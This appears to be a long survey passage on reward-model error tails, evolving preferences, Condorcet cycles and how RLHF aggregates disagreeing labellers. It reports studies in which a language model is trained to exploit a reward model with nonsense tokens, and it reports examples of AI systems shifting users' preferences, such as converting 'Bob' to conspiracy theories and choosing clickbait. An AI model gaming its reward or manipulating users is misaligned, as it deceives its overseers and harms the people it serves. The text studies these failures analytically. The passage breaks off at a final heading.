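Most direct measurements point to light tails on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found roughly normally distributed scores in both cases, using 16,000 texts generated by a language model for one and 30,000 random strings for the other. The researchers then searched for unusually high-scoring text. A model that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL of more than 13, so that text was no use for the strategy in their theorem. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) took 5,000 samples from each of several partly written answers. The upper tail of the scores closely followed a normal curve even where the rest of the distribution did not.

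These are measurements of scores, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. Nor do light tails make a score safe to optimize, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show. They studied best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model produces *n* answers and the reward model picks one. With six reward models and 10,000 answers to each mathematics or programming problem, right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones. If both are normally distributed, the best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

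*n* = exp(gap² / (2 × difference²))

where the gap is between the two average scores and the difference is between the two standard deviations. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a gap of 1 gives about 7 answers and a gap of 2 about 3,000. Beyond that point, more answers make the final choice worse. As in Bergin and Lipman's model, the trouble comes from noise that depends on the situation, here on whether the answer is right.

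In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that tails ranged from light to heavy across 500 prompts. However, they put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. No score can exceed 1, so their heavy tails are not the kind that makes the penalty fail in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

The best evidence for heavy-tailed error comes from outputs that a reward model would rarely see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they also trained a language model to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense. Under the usual KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal. The attacked model's scores kept rising, while scores from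 a second reward model not used in training rose and then fell. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in an output's probability more severely, made the tail less heavy and kept both sets of scores rising together.

In another experiment, they raised the size of each training score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This makes very high scores far more extreme but leaves the ranking of outputs, and so the preferences, unchanged. Under the KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under the Rényi penalty it typically rose and levelled off. Two reward models that agree on every comparison can therefore lead to different results, and a test of how accurately they rank outputs would not distinguish them.

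Ranking accuracy can mislead in other ways too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by whether they slow or speed up the growth of true reward during training. Measures of reward-model quality that account for these differences typically predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than standard measures did.

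## When preferences change during the process

An error changes what people do or report, but not what they want. A model with fixed preferences assumes that neither outside influences nor the model's outcomes change what people want, and that the mix of people stays the same. Dropping any of these assumptions introduces a different kind of preference dynamics. Fixed preferences also give the modeller a single standard for judging the outcome, since people want the same things at the end as at the start.

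### Three kinds of change

Preferences drift independently when causes outside the model, such as news or fashion, change them. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for language models trained on people's comparisons of outputs. Standard methods give old and new comparisons equal weight, so when tastes have changed, the old ones act as noise. Son and colleagues multiply a comparison's weight by a factor just below 1 for each period since someone made it. With a factor of 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 periods. This method did much better than standard ones when preferences drifted and about as well when they didn't. However, the drift was simulated, for example by switching the reward model that labelled the data.

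Preferences respond to outcomes when events in the model change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

Preferences can also spread without anyone changing their mind, because the people who hold them do well. Those people may have more children, or stay in a market that others leave. This differs from learning, in which an agent finds better ways to get what it already wants.

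### Five people who get used to the volume

Take the five people with ideal volumes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The assistant keeps the volume at their initial mean, 3, where the total squared loss is 10. Suppose people get used to what they hear, and each ideal moves 10% of the way towards 3 in every period. Each distance shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per period, so after *t* periods

total loss = 10 × 0.9^(2*t*)

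After ten periods, the distances are about 35% of the original ones and total loss is about 12% of what it was. The ideals are now roughly 2.3, 2.7, 3, 3.3 and 3.7. If we ask the five people how satisfied they are, we will conclude that the policy serves them better over time. But judged by their original preferences, the loss is still 10 in every period.

The same thing happens with a bad setting. At 9, which is louder than anyone wants, total loss starts at 190 but falls at the same rate, and it is below 1 after 25 periods. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) proves a similar result for a model in which people's tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. A system that keeps recommending one item the user likes even slightly will eventually get almost the highest possible rating. If the user's liking starts at 0.1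 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the step size in the model's update rule is 0.1, their liking reaches 0.7 after 24 recommendations and 0.996 after 50. Dean and Morgenstern call maximizing ratings "almost trivial" in such a model, so they studied the goal of keeping users close to their initial preferences instead. They found a method that approximately achieves this if the available items are varied enough.

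In the volume example, setting 3 beats setting 9 under both the original and the later preferences. The preferences used to judge the policy determine whether it counts as improving over time, but not which setting is best. However, under the preferences people hold after 50 periods, both settings have a total loss below 0.01, so there is little difference between a good choice and a bad one.

The result also depends on the kind of change. Suppose each ideal instead takes an independent random step every period, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the volume stays at 3, expected total loss rises from 10 to 22.5 after ten periods. Now suppose that ideals stay fixed but dissatisfied people leave a large population that starts with equal numbers at each of the five ideals. Each period, 40% of those at 1 and 5 leave, as do 10% of those at 2 and 4, while everyone at 3 stays.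 After ten periods, the average loss among those who remain falls from 2 to 0.44. Average satisfaction rises both when people adapt and when the dissatisfied leave, so the modeller has to follow individuals to tell these cases apart.

### Why speed matters

Suppose the volume starts at 9, but the assistant now tries to correct it. In each period it moves the setting a fraction *λ* of the way towards the current mean ideal, while each ideal moves a fraction *α* of the way towards the current setting. The setting and the ideals eventually meet at

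(9*α* + 3*λ*) / (*α* + *λ*)

With *α* = 0.1, they meet at 3.6 if *λ* is 0.9, at 6 if it is 0.1, and at about 8.5 if it is 0.01. Everyone ends up satisfied in all three cases, but when the assistant learns slowly, the people do most of the adjusting. Fixed preferences are the special case where *α* is zero, and assuming them is a good approximation here if *α* is much smaller than *λ*.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use the same two rules for a personal AI assistant and its user. The assistant's model of the user's values follows the user at rate *λ*, and the user's values move towards that model at rate *α*. Users also learn from a changing environment at rate *w*, and their simulations add random changes and the influence of neighbours. If the values that best suit the environment move at a steady speed *v*, a single user's values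 trail behind them by

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

At the default rates, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If *λ* were 0.02, the lag would be six times as long as without the assistant. In simulations where the environment changed suddenly, recovery times rose sharply when *α* was above 0.25 and *λ* was below 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence after such a change and updating its model of the user faster. Weakening the influence alone leaves an outdated model that later pulls the user back.

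They also prove that when preferences drift steadily, more influence from the assistant always makes the user worse off. This follows largely from their assumptions that the assistant can only pull users towards their own past values and that every environment has a best set of values. The second assumption settles in advance which preferences count.

Models of evolving preferences usually assume that behaviour changes quickly and preferences slowly. In Sandholm's *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (2001), natural selection gradually changes the distribution of preferences while players quickly learn to act on the ones they have. The modeller can then work out how players behave with their current preferences first, and which preferences will spread second.

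A slow change in preferences can still cause a sudden change in behaviour. In Granovetter's riot model, making people's thresholds slightly more varied turned a small riot into one that nearly everyone joined. Behaviour can also go back and forth when preferences or payoffs slowly respond to what most people do, as in *Cyclical behavior of evolutionary dynamics in coordination games with changing payoffs* (2021). For example, people may tire of a convention but keep following it because everyone else does. Eventually they dislike it enough to switch, and then they begin to tire of the new one.

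### When successful preferences spread

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya asked which outcomes can last when preferences evolve. People meet in random pairs and play a game whose payoffs measure fitness, or how fast their type multiplies. They act on their preferences, which need not match fitness. For example, someone may enjoy cooperating or not care about the outcome. An outcome is stable if no small group of newcomers with other preferences can earn more fitness than the incumbents.

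Which outcomes are stable depends on whether players can observe each other's preferences. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give higher average fitness if everyone used it. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, in which nobody can gain fitness by changing only their own action. In that case, every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who changes only their own action loses fitness, is stable. Possajennikov (2004) found the same division in a separate model in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games*.

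The earlier cooperation game, a prisoner's dilemma, shows why. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a population of defectors, everyone gets 1. Suppose a few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so any behaviour is consistent with their preferences. If they can recognize one another, they can cooperate among themselves for 3 and defect against everyone else for 1, so they spread. If they can't, a newcomer who cooperates will nearly always meet a defector and get 0.

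Suppose each player independently recognizes the other's preferences with probability *p*, and newcomers cooperate only when they recognize a fellow newcomer. When two of them meet, each earns on average

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

This is more than 1 for any *p* above zero, so even very rare recognition makes universal defection unstable. Dekel and his co-authors found that their conclusions about players who don't randomize mostly survive small departures from full or zero observability. But an inefficient strict equilibrium may fail with even the slightest observability, as it does here.

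It does not fail in every game. In the earlier coordination game, players earn 3 each for matching on A and 2 each for matching on B. If newcomers to a population that plays B play A only when they recognize another newcomer, each earns 3*p*² + 2(1 − *p*)² on average when two of them meet. This exceeds 2 only if *p* is above 80%, because both earn nothing when only one recognizes the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair earns 5 in total when only one recognizes the other, compared with 2 when both defect.

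The type of signal matters too. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) points out that Dekel and his co-authors assume a signal that may be rare but fully reveals the other player's preferences. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often players receive it. People may also fake their preferences, and *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) lets the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve along with preferences. Random matching is another assumption. When people choose their partners instead, as in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), both selfish preferences and preferences for efficient outcomes can fail to prevail.

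*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) applies this approach to people who choose an AI agent to act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also defect. Each player sees which kind the other has chosen but not the other's preferences. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. That extra satisfaction doesn't add to their fitness.

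With the payoffs above and an extra satisfaction of 4, conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation without the moral AI only if they make up at least a third of the population. If they make up a quarter, everyone defects and earns 1, so the shares of the two types stay the same. With the moral AI available, half of the conditional cooperators adopt it in equilibrium, and the other half cooperate when they meet an adopter. Conditional cooperators still average 1, but selfish people exploit the adopters and average 1.5. The share of conditional cooperators therefore shrinks towards one seventh, where adoption stops. By then nobody cooperates, and there are fewer conditional cooperators than there would have been without the moral AI.

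Ao and Wu find that this decline stops earlier when players sometimes can't see the other player's AI, but can go further when the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect. If people can refuse to deal with users of unconstrained AI, there is an equilibrium in which both types adopt the moral AI and earn the same. But selfish people still gain in other equilibria, so the option to refuse does not guarantee protection.

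### AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

In *Evolution of Preferences*, fitness determines which preferences spread, and the modeller need not say whether that is good. But the designer of an AI system meant to satisfy people has to decide which of their preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework for this problem, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. In each period, the system's action can change both the state of the world and how the person evaluates it. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times.

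In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 in the first period and gains 100 in each later one, so over three or more periods its best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such systems:

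| Objective | Preferences that count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end, applied to every period | Makes converting Bob optimal even over one period |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Can lock them in, or make the person miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up improving on that course, and can still cause harmful influence |
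| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one period ahead | Still rewards some influence, such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
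| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Under the initial-reward objective, the system gains nothing by changing the preferences it is scored on, but it can still harm the person it serves. For example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

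Planning over a shorter period is not a reliable remedy either. It stops the system from converting Bob under real-time reward, but it can also lead the system to choose clickbait, which earns more reward only when the planning period is too short to include the later loss of trust.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any policy if another is better under one set of preferences and no worse under the rest. Bob's two sets of preferences conflict so strongly that only inaction passes.

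Small examples like these show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also note that the influence can seem welcome when the same numbers come with a different story. If Bob dreaded exercise at first and later loved it, many people would approve of a system that got him started. So the mathematics alone can't determine which preferences should count.

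Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real settings. They argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should limit how a system may change people. One of their proposed limits is that people, judging by their final preferences, must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. Bob would be satisfied enough after his conversion to meet this limit, so it has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. Kanwal and Tran's other limits, including one on manipulation, would have to rule out his case. They sketch such a system but do not test it.

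Some evidence suggests that conversations with language models already narrow the range of ideas people express. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a feedback loop in which models learn from users and users learn from models, until a population becomes confident in false beliefs. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the study found losses of conceptual diversity that coincided with the release of new model versions, which it describes as partial support for the hypothesis. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the losses don't establish that anyone's beliefs or preferences changed.

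## Majority cycles and proofs that cover whole classes of preferences

Once preferences can differ, contain errors and change over time, a model has far more variants than anyone could run. A proof can sometimes cover them all at once, as one line of algebra covered every list of ideals in the volume example. A theorem about every distribution in a class rules out exceptions within that class, which random trials can't do, because some share of cases could still fail even if every trial succeeded. The modeller then has to ask whether the real population belongs to the class, which matters a great deal for majority cycles.

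### Three voters without a winner

Suppose three people rank options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

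An option that beats every other by majority is a Condorcet winner. With three options and no ties, a cycle occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With four or more options, there can be both a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the options it beats.

The best-known estimates of how often this happens assume impartial culture, which is also common in experiments on elections. Three voters and three options give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, of which 12 are cycles, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the probability rises to

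1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

If the three majority contests were independent coin tosses, the probability of a cycle would be 1/4, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. But someone who prefers A to B and B to C cannot prefer C to A, and this consistency makes majority cycles less likely.

More options make a Condorcet winner rarer. According to the known probabilities listed in Harrison-Trainor (2020), *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, elections with very many voters have no Condorcet winner 25% of the time with five options and 49% of the time with ten. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, proved that with at least three options and an odd number of voters no smaller than three, adding one option or two voters always lowers the chance of a Condorcet winner.

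### When impartial culture is the worst case

Few people believe that impartial culture describes real voters, but a modeller might still use it as a pessimistic bound. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that this is correct under certain conditions. In this literature a culture is the probability distribution from which each voter independently draws a ranking. Their theorem applies when

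- there are three options;
- the number of voters tends to infinity;
- the culture's own majorities are transitive, so that if at least as many people prefer A to B as the reverse, and likewise B to C, then the same is true of A to C.

The proof first shows that the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the electorate grows, unless all three pairs of options are exactly tied. If the culture has a clear majority on even one pair, a large enough electorate will almost always reproduce that majority, and transitivity ensures that the other two contests can't complete a cycle. The proof then shows that, among the cultures where all three pairs are tied, impartial culture has the highest probability of a cycle, 8.8%.

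In 1995 Bradford Jones and colleagues let voters in simulations be indifferent between options, which they considered more realistic. With about a million voters, the probability of a cycle fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. Tsetlin and colleagues point out that any other departure from impartial culture would also have lowered it, realistic or not, as long as the new culture was not itself cyclic. So the fall is not evidence that the new assumption describes voters better.

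If any of its conditions is dropped, the theorem can fail or is unproven. Tsetlin and colleagues give a type of counterexample for finite electorates. Suppose 50.2% of people rank the options A, B, C, while 24.9% rank them C, A, B and 24.9% B, C, A. This culture has no cycle, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and, narrowly, A to C. But in a sample of 1,001 voters, C beats A by chance about 45% of the time, which completes a cycle. The probability is still 10% with 100,001 voters, and falls to about one in 30,000 with a million. For more than three options, Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture that the theorem holds. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) gives an answer for that case, but only up to a constant factor.

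### A small push in either direction

The third condition excludes cyclic cultures, and such cultures exist arbitrarily close to impartial culture. In *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, List (2001) showed that slight systematic departures from impartial culture send the probability of a cycle to zero or one as the electorate grows.

Under impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of A, B and C, so each ranking has a probability of 16.7%. If one percentage point moves from CAB to ABC, a voter has a 51% chance of preferring A to C and a 51% chance of preferring B to C, while A and B remain tied. Any cycle would need C to beat A or B, so with 100,001 voters its probability is below one in a billion. If instead ABC, BCA and CAB each gain a point and their three reversals each lose one, a voter has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, B to C, and C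 to A, respectively. With 100,001 voters, a cycle is then practically certain. A survey of 1,000 people could not reliably distinguish either of these distributions from impartial culture.

The 8.8% figure is therefore extremely fragile, but it is provably an upper bound for a broad class of cultures. List expects the probability to go to zero more often than to one, because a cycle requires three majorities at once and a single suitable majority is enough to prevent it. If small departures from impartial culture are equally likely in every direction, 8.8% of them lead to a cyclic culture, because sampling error under impartial culture is also a random departure with no favoured direction and the same calculation applies. Real departures may well favour some directions. In the Mallows model, for instance, every voter's ranking scatters around the same central ranking, and Caizergues, Durand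 and colleagues note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) that the central ranking's top option becomes the Condorcet winner with probability tending to one.

All these results assume that voters draw their rankings independently, which fails when, for example, a scandal changes many people's minds together. Caizergues and colleagues observe that one can often treat voters as independent once the common cause is known, then average over the possible causes. In a very large electorate, the chance of a cycle is then roughly the chance that the common cause produces a cyclic culture. If every division of the population among the six rankings is equally likely, that chance is 1/16.

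### Single-peaked preferences

Another way to define a class is to limit which rankings people may hold but allow any share of people to hold each one. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. The ideal volumes are an example. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The median voter and everyone below form a majority that prefers this favourite to any higher option, and the same argument works in reverse for any lower option. Duncan Black published this result in 1948, and it holds however skewed or divided the population is.

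The preferences of the three voters in the first example can't be single-peaked, because each of A, B and C is some voter's last choice. On any line, one of the three options lies between the other two, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks that option last.

In a large electorate, almost every possible ranking is held by someone, so the condition almost never holds exactly, but it can still be useful when it holds approximately. Suppose M lies between L and R, and there is a cycle in which L beats M, M beats R, and R beats L. More than half of voters prefer R to L and more than half prefer L to M, so the two groups overlap, and everyone in the overlap ranks the options R, L, M. If only 5% of voters hold that ranking, the amounts by which the two majorities exceed 50% add up to at most five percentage points. The opposite cycle requires voters who rank the options L, R, M, and who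 therefore also rank M last. So when few voters rank the middle option last, a cycle is possible only if some of the contests are close.

Close contests alone do not make a majority cycle likely. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined a 2017 Dutch survey of 938 people in which the centrist party D66 narrowly beat the conservative VVD, by 342 to 327, and the VVD narrowly beat the GreenLeft party, by 376 to 368. A cycle could arise if both results were reversed. But only 50 respondents held the one ranking that favors both reversals (GreenLeft, VVD, D66), so random resampling of the respondents is very unlikely to produce a cycle.

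### Cycles in real elections

Van Deemen reviewed the evidence on real cycles in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014), but there was too little good data to settle the matter. The data are now much better. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five (0.06%) formed a cycle, compared with 8.8% under impartial culture.

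Majority cycles are also rare in actual ballots. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found no Condorcet winner in 2 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian ones. The American elections had five candidates on average. Under impartial culture, a quarter of large elections with five candidates would have no Condorcet winner. Both American cycles included at least one very close contest. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, the smallest margin in the cycle was 15 votes.

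Condorcet winners are much less common outside public elections. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 internet polls, which are typically small and offer many options, and 26% had no Condorcet winner, though some of these cases may be ties. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the elections had an option that beat all others, and another 8% had one that at least tied with all of them, leaving 6% with neither. For rankings of cities, the shares were 37% and 28%, leaving 35%. Someone who had seen only the national elections would badly underestimate how often polls and rankings like these lack a winner. Researchers now also study cycles in people's rankings of AI responses, as in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025).

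We cannot infer why cycles are rare in national elections from their low rate alone, because nearly every culture without ties or built-in cycles predicts a rate close to zero in a large electorate. Barbaro and Kurella therefore looked separately for ideological structure. They found that people rated parties lower the further the parties were from them on a left–right scale, and ranked centrist parties last less often than the parties on either side. Both findings support approximate single-peakedness as the explanation.

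### Conclusions that do not depend on the benefit function

For some results, a modeller can prove that a convenient assumption about preferences makes no difference. In *Comparing Optima*, Milgrom (1994) studied which way the best choice moves when circumstances change, for choices that trade benefits against costs. He showed that many conclusions about this direction hold for benefit functions of any shape if they hold for a simple family of them. For example, if such a conclusion about a risk-averse investor holds whenever expected returns are linear, it also holds when they are not.

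A simple case shows how this can happen. Someone who buys *x* units at price *t* gets a benefit *B*(*x*) and pays *tx*. Suppose they buy *x* at price *t* and *x*′ at a higher price *t*′. Each quantity was the best choice at its own price, so

*B*(*x*) − *tx* ≥ *B*(*x*′) − *tx*′

*B*(*x*′) − *t*′*x*′ ≥ *B*(*x*) − *t*′*x*

When we add the two lines, the benefits cancel, leaving (*t*′ − *t*)(*x*′ − *x*) ≤ 0. So the person never buys more at the higher price, whatever the shape of *B*. Since this is true of each buyer, a higher price can't raise total purchases in any population of such buyers, however varied their tastes.

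The case also suggests why checking a simple family of preferences can be enough. The comparison involves only two quantities, and we can draw a straight line through any two points on a benefit curve. If some curved benefit produced a counterexample, a linear one would produce the same counterexample when only those two quantities were for sale. The argument works only if the linear result holds for every line and every menu of quantities, so a modeller who has checked only buyers who value each unit at $5 can't use it.

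A proof of this kind gives the direction of a change but not its size. If the price rises from $4.50 to $5.50, someone who values each of ten units at $5 cuts their purchases from ten to zero. Someone who values the first unit at $10, the second at $9 and so on down to $1 cuts theirs from six to five. The proof fails if the benefit itself depends on the price, because the benefits then no longer cancel. This happens, for example, when people want a handbag more because it is expensive.

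Other work looks for the exact conditions under which such conclusions hold. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices to move in one direction as circumstances change. If this condition fails, a counterexample exists somewhere in the class. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, showed that much weaker conditions can be enough for a comparison of just two cases. In models such as Granovetter's riot, each person's benefit depends on what others do, so the modeller has to compare equilibria instead of individual choices. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Comparing Equilibria*, developed a method for this that also helps identify which assumptions are critical to a conclusion.

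### Guarantees for the worst case

A worst-case guarantee covers every preference distribution, so the modeller need not know which one is correct. But the worst distribution may be so bad that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the lowest possible probability of a Condorcet winner for any number of options and any odd number of voters who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. With three options, the minimum occurs when each voter is equally likely to have the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB, and with more options it occurs with the equivalent rotations.

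| Case | Guaranteed minimum | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 voters, 3 options | 78% | 94% |
| 101 voters, 3 options | 0.08% | about 91% |
| 3 voters, 100 options | 3% | about 26% |

The guarantee is useful for three voters and three options but has almost no value for 101 voters. Sauermann also used the result to refute William Gehrlein's earlier claim that a Condorcet winner is least likely under balanced preferences such as impartial culture. The result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues, because that theorem's third condition excludes the rotating culture.

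Smoothed analysis is a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed it to explain why some algorithms with very slow worst cases are fast in practice, and Xia adapted it to voting. An imaginary adversary chooses everyone's underlying preferences to make the outcome as bad as possible, and then each voter's ranking undergoes a small, independent random change. If the bad outcome depends on a precise coincidence, these changes will usually prevent it.

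Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of switching to a ranking drawn at random. If 10,000 voters are split exactly evenly between two options, the tie survives about 2% of the time. But if 300 voters are divided equally among the three rotating rankings, A still beats B by about 195 to 105 on average, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so the cycle almost certainly survives. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, explain the difference geometrically. Ties lie on thin boundaries in the space of possible elections, so a small disturbance moves an election off them, but cycles fill whole regions, and a small disturbance doesn't move an election out of a region if it starts deep inside.

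Xia proved that, for a fixed number of options and noise that can produce any ranking, the worst-case probability of a cycle either falls exponentially as voters are added or does not approach zero. It falls exponentially if no mixture of the preferences available to the adversary contains a cycle, counting ties as possible links. For example, it does so if every voter is more likely than not to prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. But if the model treats all options alike, the adversary can mix preferences into impartial culture, where every pair is tied, so the probability does not approach zero. A modeller must therefore already know something about the target's preferences to use the theorem to show that cycles become rare.

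Even where noise removes a problem, it may do so only when the electorate is very large. Flanigan and colleagues point out that the known bounds become weak when some changes of ranking are very unlikely, as a complete reversal of someone's opinions should be under realistic noise. They found that with Mallows noise, the number of voters needed to make ties unlikely can grow exponentially with the number of candidates under some voting rules but not others.

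### What each kind of claim licenses

Some cultures make cycles almost certain, even though cycles are very rare in national elections. A single example proves the first claim because it concerns only what is possible within a class of distributions, but showing how often cycles occur in national elections requires data from those elections.

The worst-case claim shows that a voting rule based on majority comparisons must specify what happens in a cycle, but it gives no reason to expect one. The data on national elections support a forecast that cycles will remain rare there, which weakens what Barbaro and Kurella describe as a main argument against electing Condorcet winners. The data don't support the same forecast for a small online poll about nine options. An election official in Oakland would still have needed a rule for naming a winner, even if the cycle there had been the only one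 in the country.

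## Learning from human feedback when people disagree

A developer who trains a language model on human feedback also has to turn many people's rankings into one outcome. The usual method, RLHF, treats this step as measurement rather than voting. The developer fits one reward model to the judgements of all the labellers, the people who compare responses. This normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, the logit choice rule for two options, with a single reward as everyone's utility. The preference distribution then puts all its weight on one preference, and any disagreement counts as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes labellers interchangeable. Assuming a shared reward has worked well for tasks on which people largely agree. When people disagree, the fitted reward is a compromise between their preferences, and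 the fitting method determines which compromise.

### Three labellers against two

Suppose five labellers judge three responses, B, R and G. From best to worst, three labellers rank them B, R, G and the other two rank them R, G, B. A majority prefers B to each of the others, so B is the Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, by Liu and colleagues, uses this case to show that RLHF can miss such a winner. If the developer collects every labeller's judgement of every pair, R gets the highest reward, because the best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for R, 1.24 for B and 0 for G.

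| Comparison | Share of labellers | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| B over R | 60% | 42% |
| B over G | 60% | 78% |
| R over G | 100% | 82% |

No set of three rewards reproduces the middle column. The fitting procedure instead adjusts each reward until the response's average predicted win rate equals its average recorded one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards have the same order as the recorded averages, which are 70% for R, 60% for B and 20% for G. Ranking options by their average win rate is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the result for RLHF.

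Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. If the reference model produces B and R equally often, the trained model produces R more often than B by a factor of exp(0.31/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. This factor is 1.4 at *λ* = 1 and about 21 at *λ* = 0.1.

R isn't obviously the wrong answer, since two of the five rank B last and nobody ranks R last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses, and report the standard complaint that this rewards blandness.

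A more serious problem is that the winner depends on G, which everyone considers worse than R. If the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from a pool, R gets a higher reward than B only if G makes up more than a fifth of the pool. With one copy of each response, G's share is a third and R wins. If the pool contains three wordings of B, three of R and one of G, G's share is a seventh and B wins, even though everyone's preferences are the same as before. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so this can easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer must then decide how to measure similarity.

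All of this assumes that each response can have any reward, independently of the others. Real reward models compute rewards from shared features, and Ge and co-authors proved that when rewards are linear in fixed features, the fitted model can give one response a higher reward than another even when every labeller prefers the second. The voting rule alone therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to disagreement.

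### One labeller for each comparison

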